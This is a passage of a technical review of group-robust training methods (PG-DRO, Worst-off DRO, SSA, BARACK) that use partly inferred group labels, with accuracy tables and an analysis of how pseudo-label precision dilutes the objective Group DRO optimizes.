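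A developer can at least check whether the predicted probabilities of "man" over all blond people add up to roughly the number of blond men, which a random annotated sample can estimate. If 560 annotated blond people include 32 men, the 95% interval for the men's share runs from about 4% to 8%, so a predictor whose probabilities average 10% would fail. A predictor with the right total would pass even if it assigned the high probabilities to the wrong images.

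### Training with group probabilities

Sampling adds random variation, since a person with a probability of 30% counts fully as a man in some draws and not at all in others. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, avoid this by splitting each sample between groups. Their method, PG-DRO, counts 30% of such a person's loss toward blond men and 70% toward blond women. If $\hat Q_{ig}$ is the probability that sample $i$ belongs to group $g$ (zero for groups of other classes), PG-DRO minimizes

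$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat Q_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat Q_{ig}$$

The group size $\tilde n_g$ is now a sum of probabilities, and the term with $C$ is the correction for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues used. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary Group DRO.

The reasoning behind Lemma 4 applies here too. With correct probabilities and enough data, the weighted average equals the group's true expected loss. Ghosal and Li are instead motivated by Waterbirds backgrounds that contain both land and water and so don't fit a single label.

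Like sampling, PG-DRO is vulnerable to wrong probabilities. If the predictor gave blond women an average probability of 5% of being men, and blond men an average of 95%, women would hold 46% of the weight in the group "blond men". Giving all samples their most probable label would exclude from this group every woman whose probability of being a man is below 50%. Ghosal and Li train the predictor with "weighted sampling based on the frequency of the samples", which probably means that rare groups appear more often than in the data. They describe no correction for the resulting probabilities.

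They compared most-probable labels and probabilities from the same kind of predictor, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Annotations for the group predictor | Waterbirds: most probable | Waterbirds: probabilities | CelebA: most probable | CelebA: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole validation split | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 5% of the validation split | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
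| None (zero-shot) | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Probabilities did better in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.0 points. With the whole validation split, the standard deviation of PG-DRO over three runs was 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. Each CelebA difference amounts to only two to four test photographs of blond men, so no single comparison there is convincing. Still, the consistent direction of the differences is evidence for a small benefit.

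Ghosal and Li also list four comparisons with a semi-supervised predictor, in which probabilities did better than most-probable labels three times and tied once. These are less informative, because the worst-group accuracies for most-probable labels are identical to those published for SSA and were evidently copied from that paper. The gains on CelebA were 0.0 and 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 and 1.9 points with the supervised predictor. This would make sense if semi-supervised training pushed the probabilities toward 0 and 1, leaving little difference between the two kinds of label. But on Waterbirds the gain was about two points in both cases.

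An artificial dataset helps to distinguish uncertainty caused by ambiguous samples from uncertainty caused by the predictor. It has 4,000 points with two features, one determined by the class and the other by the spurious attribute. The class and the attribute agree for 95% of the points. The group predictor was trained on 100 annotated points, and a random draw of that size would include about five from the minority groups. The predictor was often unsure about minority points, and giving each point its most probable label put some of them in the wrong group. The classifier trained with the probabilities relied more on the class feature and had higher worst-group accuracy than the one trained with the most probable labels.

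The attribute's two values lie at $-1$ and $1$, with a standard deviation of only 0.22, so a predictor with enough annotations would almost never be unsure. The experiment therefore suggests that probabilities also help when the uncertainty comes from a lack of annotations, as it usually does when the group-labeled set is small.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) proposes a variant that trains the group predictor and the final classifier together, without a separate first stage. Because the predictor is no longer trained separately to predict the attribute, there is less reason to expect its outputs to be correct probabilities, so Lemma 4 offers little support for this variant.

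### Optimizing against the worst assignment

A more cautious approach does not infer the missing groups. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) consider every group assignment compatible with the annotations and train against the one with the highest loss. They avoid pseudo-labels because inferring a sensitive attribute can violate a person's privacy or give them the wrong demographic label.

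Their method, Worst-off DRO, adds a second maximum to the objective of Group DRO:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \max_{\hat g \in \mathcal C}\ \sum_j q_j\, \frac{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}}$$

Here $\hat g_{ij}$ is the fraction of sample $i$ assigned to group $j$. The set $\mathcal C$ contains the allowed assignments. Annotated samples must keep their true group, and the share of each group must stay within $\epsilon$ of an estimate $\bar p_j$. Training repeats three steps:

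1. Find the allowed assignment with the highest weighted loss, using a standard solver.
2. Take a gradient step on the classifier's parameters $\theta$.
3. Increase the weights $q_j$ of groups with high losses, as in Group DRO.

If the true assignment belongs to $\mathcal C$, the worst assignment in $\mathcal C$ has at least as high a loss, so the objective is an upper bound on the true Group DRO loss (Lemma 1 in the paper). A classifier with a low Worst-off DRO loss then also has a low loss on every true group. But minimizing an upper bound doesn't necessarily minimize the true loss, especially if the bound is loose.

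Lemmas 2 and 3 concern the probability that $\mathcal C$ contains the true assignment. When the shares come from $K$ annotated samples out of $N$, and the allowed deviation is $\delta + \epsilon$, this probability is at least

$$1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2} - 2e^{-2K\delta^2}$$

With 993 annotated CelebA photographs, $\delta$ must be about 0.043 to keep the last term at 5%. Eight of them show blond men, an estimated share of 0.8%, so the constraint would allow any share from zero to about 5%, which is more than 8,000 photographs. An exact 95% interval for the share is much narrower, from about 0.35% to 1.6%, so a developer could use a tighter constraint for this group.

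The estimate also requires that group labels are missing completely at random. Balanced annotation violates this condition, as does one group being less willing to reveal their membership. Lokhande and colleagues suggest using a larger $\epsilon$ in such cases, but this loosens the bound further.

They also show which group each sample joins in the worst assignment. With no annotations and fixed shares, the solver maximizes a sum of losses, each multiplied by a factor proportional to $q_j / \bar p_j$ for the assigned group. This factor is largest for small groups with high weights, and the sum is largest when the highest losses have the largest factors. If the blond male group had a fixed size of 1,387 and the largest factor in the blond class, the solver would fill it with the 1,387 blond people with the highest losses. Many of them might be women, and men with low losses would go to the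 blond female group.

Worst-off DRO therefore resembles the earlier methods that give more weight to misclassified samples, and the group shares limit how many samples get the extra weight. Lokhande and colleagues report better results for minority groups on three image datasets and one tabular dataset, without losing overall accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues comment that its worst-group performance is better than ERM's but substantially lower than that of methods that infer the groups, possibly because the bound is loose.

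### Comparing the options

None of these experiments compares all the options on the same data. The table shows how each option would treat a blond person with a 30% probability of being a man, and the most relevant evidence for that option. Accuracies are for the worst group, with the whole validation split annotated.

| Option | Treatment of the person | What it depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
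| Most probable label (SSA, BARACK) | Woman | Few uncertain minority samples | 88.0% on Waterbirds and 88.6% on CelebA, in the comparison by Ghosal and Li |
| Random label below a threshold (CGL) | Man with probability 5.7%, if the threshold is above 70% | Low confidence on wrong predictions | Accuracy gap of 27.3 points instead of 35.8 on UTKFace with MFD; worst-group accuracy not measured |
| Label sampled from the predicted probabilities | Man with probability 30% | Correct probabilities for each image | Theorem 3 only; no experiment |
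| Group probabilities (PG-DRO) | 30% of the loss counts toward men, 70% toward women | Correct probabilities for each image | 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, in the same comparison |
| Worst assignment (Worst-off DRO) | Man if the classifier's loss on the person is among the highest | Accurate group shares; labels missing at random | Upper bound on the true loss; according to Sohoni and colleagues, better than ERM but worse than inferring the groups |

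## Training the final classifier on inferred groups, and the accuracy reported

Once every training sample has a group, annotated or inferred, the second stage trains a classifier for the original task. SSA and BARACK both do this with Group DRO, which shifts weight toward the groups with the highest loss. They differ mainly in how they use the annotated samples:

1. Give each unannotated training sample its pseudo-group.
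2. In BARACK, add the annotated training samples with their true groups. In SSA, keep all annotated samples out of training and reserve them for validation.
3. Train a new network with Group DRO, starting from a pretrained one. BARACK draws all groups equally often and adds the correction $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ for small groups, with $C = 2$ on Waterbirds and $C = 3$ on CelebA.
4. During training, measure accuracy on each true group of the annotated validation samples and note the lowest.
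5. Keep the network, among all settings and stopping points tried, for which this lowest accuracy is highest.

Keeping true labels matters most when the minority group is tiny. With 32 annotations per group on Waterbirds, BARACK has true group labels for 32 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its predictor correctly classifies at least 91.5% of each group, so it should label about 22 of the other 24 correctly, for a total of about 54 out of 56. On CelebA, 32 annotations cover only 2.3% of the blond men, so the result depends almost entirely on the predictor.

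SSA's final classifier trains on none of the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation split, although the training set has fewer than half as many. SSA keeps these images for choosing when to stop training, because a network can memorize its training images, and its accuracy on them would be useless for that choice.

### Choosing settings on true annotations

Settings can matter more than the training method. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, stopping early raised Group DRO's accuracy on blond men by 47 points. A developer needs annotated minority samples to notice such a difference.

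A few annotations measure a group's accuracy only coarsely. SSA's smallest CelebA experiment has 8 annotated blond men, and a classifier that is right on 87% of blond men would get all 8 right about a third of the time. When that happens, another group has the lowest measured accuracy, and blond men no longer affect the choice.

The selected network's validation accuracy is also higher, on average, than its true accuracy. If ten networks each classify 84% of blond men correctly and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 93% on 32 annotated blond men. SSA and BARACK avoid this bias in their published figures by measuring accuracy on a separate, fully annotated test set, which a developer with few annotations won't have.

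JTT (Just Train Twice) gives extra weight to samples that an ordinary network misclassifies and uses group annotations only to choose settings. Its accuracy can still depend heavily on how many annotations are available for that choice. On Waterbirds, Nam and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 86.7% with the whole validation split but 76.0% with 5% of it, about 60 images. On CelebA, the same reduction did not lower worst-group accuracy, which was 81.1% with the whole split and 82.2% with 5%.

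SSA lost only 1.9 points on Waterbirds under the same reduction. But Nam and colleagues took the second stage's learning rate and penalty on large parameter values from the JTT paper, so they used their small annotated set to choose little besides the stopping point. The JTT researchers had the whole validation split available when choosing those settings, so the results with 5% probably depend partly on annotations outside the 5%.

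### Why selecting on inferred groups is risky

A developer could save annotations by running the group predictor on the validation data too. The measured accuracy of a pseudo-group is then a mixture. If $\pi$ is its group precision, and the predictor's errors are unrelated to the classifier's,

$$\text{acc}(\text{pseudo-group}) = \pi \cdot \text{acc}(\text{true members}) + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{acc}(\text{outsiders})$$

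Suppose again that the predictor recognizes 90% of each blond group in CelebA, so that men make up only 35% of its pseudo-group "blond men". Two invented classifiers, both right on more than 90% of non-blond people, would then score as follows:

| Classifier | Blond men | Blond women | Pseudo-group "blond men" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| B | 65% | 97% | 86% |

Choosing a classifier by its worst-group accuracy on the inferred groups leads to B, even though B's true worst-group accuracy is 15 points lower. The blond men whom the predictor mislabels as women don't correct this, because they make up less than 1% of the inferred group of blond women and so barely affect its accuracy.

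If the same predictor infers group labels for both the training and validation data, it makes the same kinds of errors in both. A systematic error that weakens the final classifier then also distorts the validation accuracy that should expose the problem.

Precision can be much lower than 35%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) obtained group labels with SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced a network's predictions. For minority groups, as few as 20% of the labels were correct. At that precision, four fifths of the samples used to measure a pseudo-group's accuracy would come from outside the group.

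GEORGE, the earlier method without group labels, selects on groups it infers by clustering. In the comparison by Sohoni and colleagues, it reached 53.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, while BARACK reached 83.8% with 32 annotations per group. GEORGE also trains on the clusters, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

### SSA's results

Nam and colleagues compared SSA with Group DRO trained on true group labels, running each three times. They took the ERM figures from the JTT paper. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy:

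| Dataset | ERM | SSA, 5% of validation split | SSA, whole validation split | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 87.1 ± 0.7 / 92.6 | 89.0 ± 0.6 / 92.2 | 89.2 ± 0.2 / 91.8 |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 86.7 ± 1.1 / 92.8 | 89.8 ± 1.3 / 92.8 | 88.5 ± 1.2 / 93.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 76.5 ± 1.9 / 80.4 | 76.6 ± 0.7 / 79.9 | 76.6 ± 0.4 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 69.5 ± 1.2 / 89.1 | 69.9 ± 2.0 / 88.2 | 69.1 ± 1.5 / 87.7 |

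With the whole validation split, SSA is as accurate as training on true group labels on all four datasets, to within the variation between runs. Its 1.3-point lead on CelebA is about one standard deviation of either method and amounts to two or three test photographs, so it isn't evidence that inferred groups are better than true ones.

Annotating the whole validation split is a lot of work. The split has 19,867 photographs for CelebA and 82,462 sentence pairs for MultiNLI, which is 40% the size of MultiNLI's training set. The results with only 5% of the split annotated are therefore more useful. Accuracy in that case is 1.8 points lower than with true group labels on CelebA and 2.1 points lower on Waterbirds. Three runs are too few to rule out chance as the cause of the CelebA gap, but one would expect a loss when the group predictor misses a quarter of the blond men.

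Nearly all of the gain from more annotations came from increasing them from 5% to 10% of the split, and the later changes are small enough to be noise. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with 5% of the split, 90.0% with 10%, 88.9% with 20% and 89.8% with all of it. On Waterbirds, the same fractions gave 87.1%, 88.9%, 88.9% and 89.0%.

The benefit over methods that use annotations only for selection varies more. SSA with the whole split beat JTT by 8.7 points on CelebA, 4.0 on MultiNLI and 2.3 on Waterbirds, but by only 0.6 on CivilComments. On CivilComments, even the true labels used in training are coarser than the groups used in evaluation.

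### BARACK's results

Sohoni and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies for BARACK's four annotation budgets:

| Method | U-MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.4 ± 0.5 | 60.6 ± 3.3 | 39.7 ± 3.0 | 88.4 ± 1.4 |
| BARACK, 8 per group | 96.2 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 5.9 | 81.1 ± 3.2 | 90.4 ± 1.9 |
| BARACK, 16 per group | 96.4 ± 1.0 | 86.9 ± 2.3 | 83.0 ± 4.1 | 90.5 ± 3.3 |
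| BARACK, 32 per group | 96.9 ± 0.9 | 89.6 ± 0.9 | 83.8 ± 2.7 | 94.5 ± 1.1 |
| BARACK, 64 per group | 97.4 ± 0.8 | – | 84.3 ± 2.0 | 95.2 ± 0.8 |
| Group DRO, true labels | 98.6 ± 0.2 | 90.9 ± 0.2 | 89.3 ± 0.9 | 97.0 ± 0.3 |

(Waterbirds has no entry for 64 because its smallest group has only 56 training images.)

On CelebA, eight annotations per group close 83% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and training with true group labels, and 64 close 90%. Going from eight to 64 raised worst-group accuracy by only 3.2 points, to 84.3%, which is still clearly below the 89.3% reached with true labels, given the spread and the number of runs. Average accuracy was about 93% for every number of annotations tested, the same as with true labels.

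A few annotations used to infer groups also help more than a large annotated set used only to choose a method's settings. Sohoni and colleagues used the whole annotated validation split to choose settings for JTT and for EIIL, which divides the training data into groups using an ordinary classifier. With 19,867 annotations on CelebA, EIIL reached 81.3% and JTT reached 77.8%. BARACK reached 83.0% with 128 annotations, counting both training and validation.

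This advantage is smaller on the other datasets. On Waterbirds, BARACK reached 83.0% with eight annotations per group, below JTT (88.0%) and EIIL (87.3%), and overtook both only with 32 per group. On U-MNIST, EIIL (97.2%) stayed ahead until BARACK had 64 per group.

### Why the two papers' figures don't rank the methods

At first sight, SSA's 86.7% on CelebA with 5% of the validation split beats BARACK's 84.3% with 64 annotations per group. But the experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

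| CelebA experiments | SSA | BARACK |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest number of annotations | 993, including 8 blond men | 64, including 16 blond men |
| Validation of the final classifier | All the annotated samples | A separate half of the annotations |
| Learning rate and penalty in the second stage | Fixed in advance | Best of three combinations, chosen anew in each run |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 |
| Passes through the training data | 300, as stated | 50 |
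| Worst-group accuracy of ERM | 47.2% | 39.7% |
| Worst-group accuracy of Group DRO with true labels | 88.5% | 89.3% |

SSA used far more annotated people than BARACK but fewer annotated blond men, so it isn't clear which method had the larger annotation budget. Unlike basic BARACK, SSA also trains its group predictor on the unannotated photographs. Comparing the published figures can't separate the effect of this difference in method from the effects of the differences in the table.

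SSA's stated training length of 300 passes on CelebA is doubtful too. On Waterbirds, 300 passes through 4,795 images took 2.3 hours, or about 174 images per second. At that speed, the 12 hours that Nam and colleagues report for CelebA would allow about 46 passes. The 300 may be a misprint, since 50 passes were common on CelebA.

The baselines that appear in both papers show how much such differences can change a result. EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.7% in the SSA paper, where the figure was copied from the original publication, and 87.3% in the BARACK paper, where it comes from rerunning the method. JTT's accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% in the SSA paper and 77.8% in the BARACK paper. A 2.4-point difference between SSA and BARACK is smaller than either of these gaps.

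### Replacing Group DRO with Correct-N-Contrast

Inferred groups can also be used with other robust training methods. Nam and colleagues tried them with Correct-N-Contrast, which trains the network to represent samples similarly if they share a class but differ in the spurious attribute, such as background, and differently if they share the attribute but differ in class. An image's background then becomes a poor predictor of its representation.

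In its original form, the method has no group labels for training. It trains an ordinary classifier first and uses that classifier's predictions as a stand-in for the attribute, because a network that relies on backgrounds will often predict "waterbird" when it sees water. Nam and colleagues put SSA's inferred attribute in its place:

1. Draw 16 samples from each pseudo-group.
2. For a given sample, such as a waterbird on water, take the waterbirds on land as the positive set $B^+$ and the landbirds on water as the negative set $B^-$.
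3. Compute the contrastive loss below and combine it with the ordinary classification loss.

$$\frac{1}{|B^+|} \sum_{z^+ \in B^+} -\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z^+ / \kappa)}{\sum_{z' \in B^+ \cup B^-} \exp(z \cdot z' / \kappa)}$$

Here $z$ is the network's representation of the given sample, $z \cdot z^+$ measures similarity, and $\kappa$ is a temperature that controls how strongly differences in similarity count (0.1 on Waterbirds). Suppose the waterbird on water has a similarity of 0.8 to every landbird on water and 0.6 to every waterbird on land. The loss is then 4.90. If training swaps the two similarities, the loss drops to 2.90, close to its minimum of $\log 16 = 2.77$.

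Because the class is known, a wrongly predicted attribute can't make the loss pull together two samples of different classes. If the predictor mistakes a waterbird on water for one on land, the loss pulls two waterbirds on water together, which doesn't reduce the influence of the background.

The worst-group accuracies with the whole validation split were:

| Training method | Groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
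|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | True | 89.2 ± 0.2 | 88.5 ± 1.2 |
| Group DRO | Inferred by SSA | 89.0 ± 0.6 | 89.8 ± 1.3 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | True | 90.0 ± 0.6 | 87.4 ± 0.9 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Inferred by SSA | 89.2 ± 0.2 | 87.6 ± 0.3 |

Inferred groups again did about as well as true ones, so SSA's labels are useful beyond Group DRO. Neither training method was better on both datasets.

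It is less clear whether Correct-N-Contrast needs these labels. *SAGE* (2026) lists 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA for the original version, which uses group annotations only for validation. The CelebA figure is higher than Nam and colleagues got even with true labels. Differences in implementation evidently matter at least as much here as the quality of the group labels.

The original version also depends on a spurious attribute that an ordinary classifier picks up. Sohoni and colleagues found that it did very well on Waterbirds and CelebA, and better than BARACK on CelebA. On U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10, where the small groups don't contradict any correlation, its worst-group accuracy was lower than ERM's even after they tuned it.

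### Computing cost

Nam and colleagues timed both stages of SSA on a single Nvidia Titan Xp graphics card:

| Dataset | First stage | Group DRO | Total, relative to Group DRO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 9 hours | 2.3 hours | 4.9 times |
| CelebA | 6 hours | 12 hours | 1.5 times |
| MultiNLI | 12 hours | 6.2 hours | 2.9 times |
| CivilComments | 21 hours | 12.5 hours | 2.7 times |

The predictors for the three folds are independent, so a developer with three GPUs could train them in parallel and cut the first stage to a third of the time. Nam and colleagues didn't try to shorten the predictors' training. Methods such as JTT also need a preliminary training run.

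Tuning adds to these times. On the image datasets, tuning the first stage covered three learning rates and two penalties. Trying all six combinations on every fold would take 36 hours on CelebA.

Sohoni and colleagues give no running times, but the first stage of basic BARACK must take much less compute than the second, since on CelebA it processes only about 1.6% as many images. Except in the semi-supervised version, BARACK's total compute is therefore close to that of Group DRO alone.

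### Later comparisons and current accuracy

Later papers often include SSA in their comparisons without running it again. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA and 69.9% on CivilComments. These figures and their rounded standard deviations are the same as those from 2022, so such tables don't independently confirm SSA's accuracy.

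SSA also worked on CMNIST, a dataset that its developers, Nam and colleagues, never tested. CMNIST consists of handwritten digits whose color correlates with the class. Its makers flipped a quarter of the labels, so the best accuracy one can expect is about 75%. Jo and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 71.1% for SSA, 73.1% for Group DRO with true group labels and 3.4% for ERM. The SSA figure must come from somewhere other than Nam and colleagues' experiments.

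GIC, which Han and Zou published in 2024, is a more recent successor to the two-stage approach. It trains its attribute predictor with the help of comparison data whose group proportions differ from the training set's, then typically runs Group DRO on the inferred groups.

Two methods from 2026 use the annotated samples without inferring groups. POTER, by Jo and colleagues, gives more weight to training samples that resemble annotated minority samples. The other, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, refits the last layer of a network on the annotated samples. These are the reported worst-group accuracies:

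| Method | Group annotations | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| SSA (2022) | Validation split | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| GIC (2024) | Validation split | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| POTER (2026) | Validation split | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| ProME (2026) | Validation split | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |

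On CelebA, results have changed little since 2022. All the methods that use annotations are within 1.1 points of one another, a difference of about two test photographs. On Waterbirds, the best result is now four points higher than SSA's, and also higher than Group DRO's with true labels.

The results in the CivilComments column may be less comparable. Jo and colleagues evaluate on 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of identity and class, but the dataset also comes with a division into four groups. ProME's 78.7% is so far above the other results that a different choice of groups could partly explain it. ProME's main comparison also takes its baseline figures from earlier papers, each with its own experimental protocol.

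For POTER, Jo and colleagues still train ResNet-50 on images and BERT, a language model from 2018, on text, as Nam and colleagues did, so newer networks don't explain the progress. The figures are therefore of little use for predicting how the two-stage procedure would perform with current vision or language models. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* is the nearest application from 2026, but it uses inferred groups to guide the compression of a dataset rather than for Group DRO.

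SSA and BARACK assume that the class labels are correct. Jo and colleagues also tested what happens when some are wrong, by flipping training labels at random. With 10% flipped, Group DRO's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 66.9% on CelebA, even with true group annotations. With 30% flipped, it fell to 52.2% and 54.8%. Jo and colleagues expect SSA and GIC to share this weakness because both rely on Group DRO, but they didn't test either with flipped labels.

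The group sizes in Waterbirds support this expectation. Flipping 10% of the labels mislabels about 350 landbirds on land as waterbirds and leaves only about 50 actual waterbirds on land with the correct label. SSA combines the recorded class with the inferred background, so 87% of its pseudo-group "waterbirds on land" would be landbirds even if it recognized every background correctly.

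## How wrong minority-group labels change what is being optimized

A wrong group label moves a photograph's loss from one group's average to another's. The predictor can miss members of a minority group, which lowers recall, or include members of the majority in it, which lowers precision. These two errors affect Group DRO differently, and small groups are especially vulnerable to the second.

### How recall and group size determine precision

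Suppose a class contains a minority group of $n_{\min}$ samples and a majority group of $n_{\text{maj}}$, and the predictor recognizes them with recalls $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\text{maj}}$. The minority pseudo-group then contains $R_{\min} n_{\min}$ true members and $(1-R_{\text{maj}})\, n_{\text{maj}}$ samples from the majority. Its precision $\pi$ is the share of true members:

$$\pi = \frac{R_{\min}\, n_{\min}}{R_{\min}\, n_{\min} + (1-R_{\text{maj}})\, n_{\text{maj}}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{n_{\text{maj}}}{n_{\min}} \cdot \dfrac{1-R_{\text{maj}}}{R_{\min}}}$$

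The number of majority examples wrongly placed in the minority pseudo-group, relative to the minority's true size, is the error rate on the majority times the ratio of the group sizes. In CelebA's blond class, women outnumber men 16.5 to 1, so each percentage point of error on blond women adds 229 women to a pseudo-group meant for 1,387 men.

Nam and colleagues report SSA's recalls but not its precision. The next table gives the precision implied by those recalls, assuming they hold on the whole training set, which has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women.

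| Annotated photographs | Pseudo-labels used to train the predictor | Men found | Women added | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the validation split | None | 976 | 686 | 70% | 59% |
| | Fixed threshold | 1,060 | 275 | 76% | 79% |
| | Group-wise thresholds | 1,160 | 1,121 | 84% | 51% |
| 5% of the validation split | None | 953 | 847 | 69% | 53% |
| | Fixed threshold | 940 | 366 | 68% | 72% |
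| | Group-wise thresholds | 1,050 | 1,670 | 76% | 39% |

With 5% of the split and group-wise thresholds, which accept about equally many pseudo-labels from each group, the pseudo-group "blond men" has 2,720 members, almost twice as many as the true group, and most of them are women. The predictor labels 92.7% of blond women correctly, but the other 7.3% outnumber all the blond men in the data.

SSA and BARACK both choose the predictor whose lowest recall across groups is highest. This criterion favors the group-wise thresholds over the fixed one, although their precision is 33 points lower. To have high precision, a predictor would need to recognize almost all of the majority correctly. With 76% recall on blond men, 90% precision would require 99.5% recall on blond women, and none of the six predictors exceeds 98.8%.

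### The loss that Group DRO sees

Suppose the current classifier has an average loss of 0.60 on blond men and 0.05 on blond women, and the predictor's errors are unrelated to these losses. With the group-wise labels from 5% of the split, the two pseudo-groups have these average losses:

$$\text{"blond men": } 0.39 \times 0.60 + 0.61 \times 0.05 \approx 0.26$$

$$\text{"blond women": } 0.016 \times 0.60 + 0.984 \times 0.05 \approx 0.06$$

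The pseudo-group "blond men" still has the higher loss, so weight shifts toward it, as it should. But the difference in loss between the two groups has shrunk from 0.55 to 0.20.

Almost all of this dilution comes from the added women. If the predictor missed 337 randomly chosen men and added no women, the other 1,050 would be a random sample of blond men, with an expected loss of 0.60. Group DRO would still minimize the right quantity, but the estimated loss would be about 15% noisier because there would be fewer examples. If the predictor instead found every man but added the 1,670 women, the pseudo-group's loss would be 0.30, and group DRO would optimize a different objective because the pseudo-group would include majority members.

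Group DRO's exponential updates change the ratio between two groups' weights according to the difference between their losses, so the smaller difference slows the shift of weight. At these losses, shifting the same amount of weight toward blond men would take about 2.7 times as many updates as with true labels.

The second limitation is that the precision of the pseudo-labels caps the weight blond men can receive, no matter how many updates are made. Because the objective is linear in the group weights, as *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes, the weight of the group labeled "blond men" can approach 100% while its loss is the highest. But only 39% of that weight would fall on men, and 61% on women. That 39% share is still about 45 times the 0.85% that blond men get under ERM, which helps explain how a classifier can improve greatly with such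 imprecise labels.

Low precision can also make Group DRO stop too early. Suppose that training has brought the highest loss of any other pseudo-group down to 0.10, with blond women still at 0.05. Once the loss of the pseudo-group "blond men" has also fallen to 0.10, Group DRO no longer has a reason to favor it. The loss on actual blond men would then be

$$\frac{0.10 - 0.61 \times 0.05}{0.39} \approx 0.18$$

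It would be 0.12 at the fixed threshold's precision of 72%, and 0.10 with true labels. Dilution can even hide the worst group completely. If non-blond women had a loss of 0.30 and blond men had a loss of 0.60, the pseudo-group "blond men" would rank second with a loss of 0.26, so the weight would shift to non-blond women.

The 337 missed men are in the pseudo-group "blond women", which has 21,547 people and a low average loss, so they get very little weight. Once the pseudo-group's weight falls below 13%, each missed man has less weight than under ERM, where every photograph has a weight of 1/162,770. A classifier that stops relying on gender for the men in the other pseudo-group will probably still do better on the missed men too.

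The small-group correction $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ also changes. With $C = 3$, BARACK's value for CelebA, it adds 0.08 to the loss of a group of 1,387 examples but only 0.06 to the loss of a group of 2,720.

These calculations describe the objective, and changes in it don't translate directly into accuracy. With 5% of the split, SSA's final accuracy on blond men was only 1.8 points below that of Group DRO with true labels. If SSA's labels were as imprecise as the table suggests, heavy dilution of the group did little harm to accuracy.

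### BARACK's bound on the excess loss

Sohoni and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on the harm from wrong group labels. Let $\mathcal L_{\text{robust}}(\theta)$ be a classifier's expected loss on its worst true group, and $\mathcal L^*_{\text{robust}}$ the lowest value that any classifier in the chosen family can reach. Theorem 1 assumes that the predictor mislabels at most a share $r$ of each group. If $q$ is the smallest group's share of the data and $n$ the number of training samples, then with high probability

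$$\mathcal L_{\text{robust}}(\hat\theta) \le \mathcal L^*_{\text{robust}} + \tilde O\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

The first term comes from wrong group labels and the second from the limited number of samples. The proof has four steps:

1. Bound the contamination. At most a share $r$ of the outsiders can enter pseudo-group $g$, which contains at least $(1-r)q$ of the data. Outsiders therefore make up at most $\frac{r}{q(1-r)}$ of it.
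2. Compare the losses. If every loss lies between 0 and $B$, the average loss of the pseudo-group differs from that of the true group by at most $3B \min\{\frac{r}{q(1-r)}, 1\}$. The factor of 3 covers the added outsiders, the missing members and the changed share of the members who remain.
3. Account for the finite sample. Each pseudo-group has at least about $q(1-r)n$ training samples, so its measured loss differs from its expected loss by roughly $1/\sqrt{qn}$.
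4. Compare the classifiers. If the errors in steps 2 and 3 add up to at most $\epsilon$ for every group, minimizing the largest measured loss costs at most $2\epsilon$. The chosen classifier may be $\epsilon$ worse than it appears, and the best one may appear $\epsilon$ worse than it is.

Dividing by $q$ makes the bound loose when $q$ is small. When $r$ reaches about $q$, an error rate of 0.85% on CelebA, the contamination bound in the first step reaches 100%. Beyond this point, the theorem allows a pseudo-group to consist entirely of examples from other groups, and the bound no longer rules out any possible loss. With the constants included, the requirement is stricter. The excess loss can never exceed $B$, so a bound of $2 \times 3B \cdot \frac{r}{q(1-r)}$ is informative only if $r$ is below about $q/6$, or 0.14% on CelebA.

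BARACK's own predictors were far from this range. The table uses their lowest group recall with 32 annotations per group. Its last column shows the difference in final worst-group accuracy between BARACK and Group DRO with true labels.

| Dataset | Smallest share $q$ | Highest error rate $r$ | $r/q$ | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.17% | 8.5% | 7 | 1.3 points |
| CelebA | 0.85% | 14.1% | 17 | 5.5 points |
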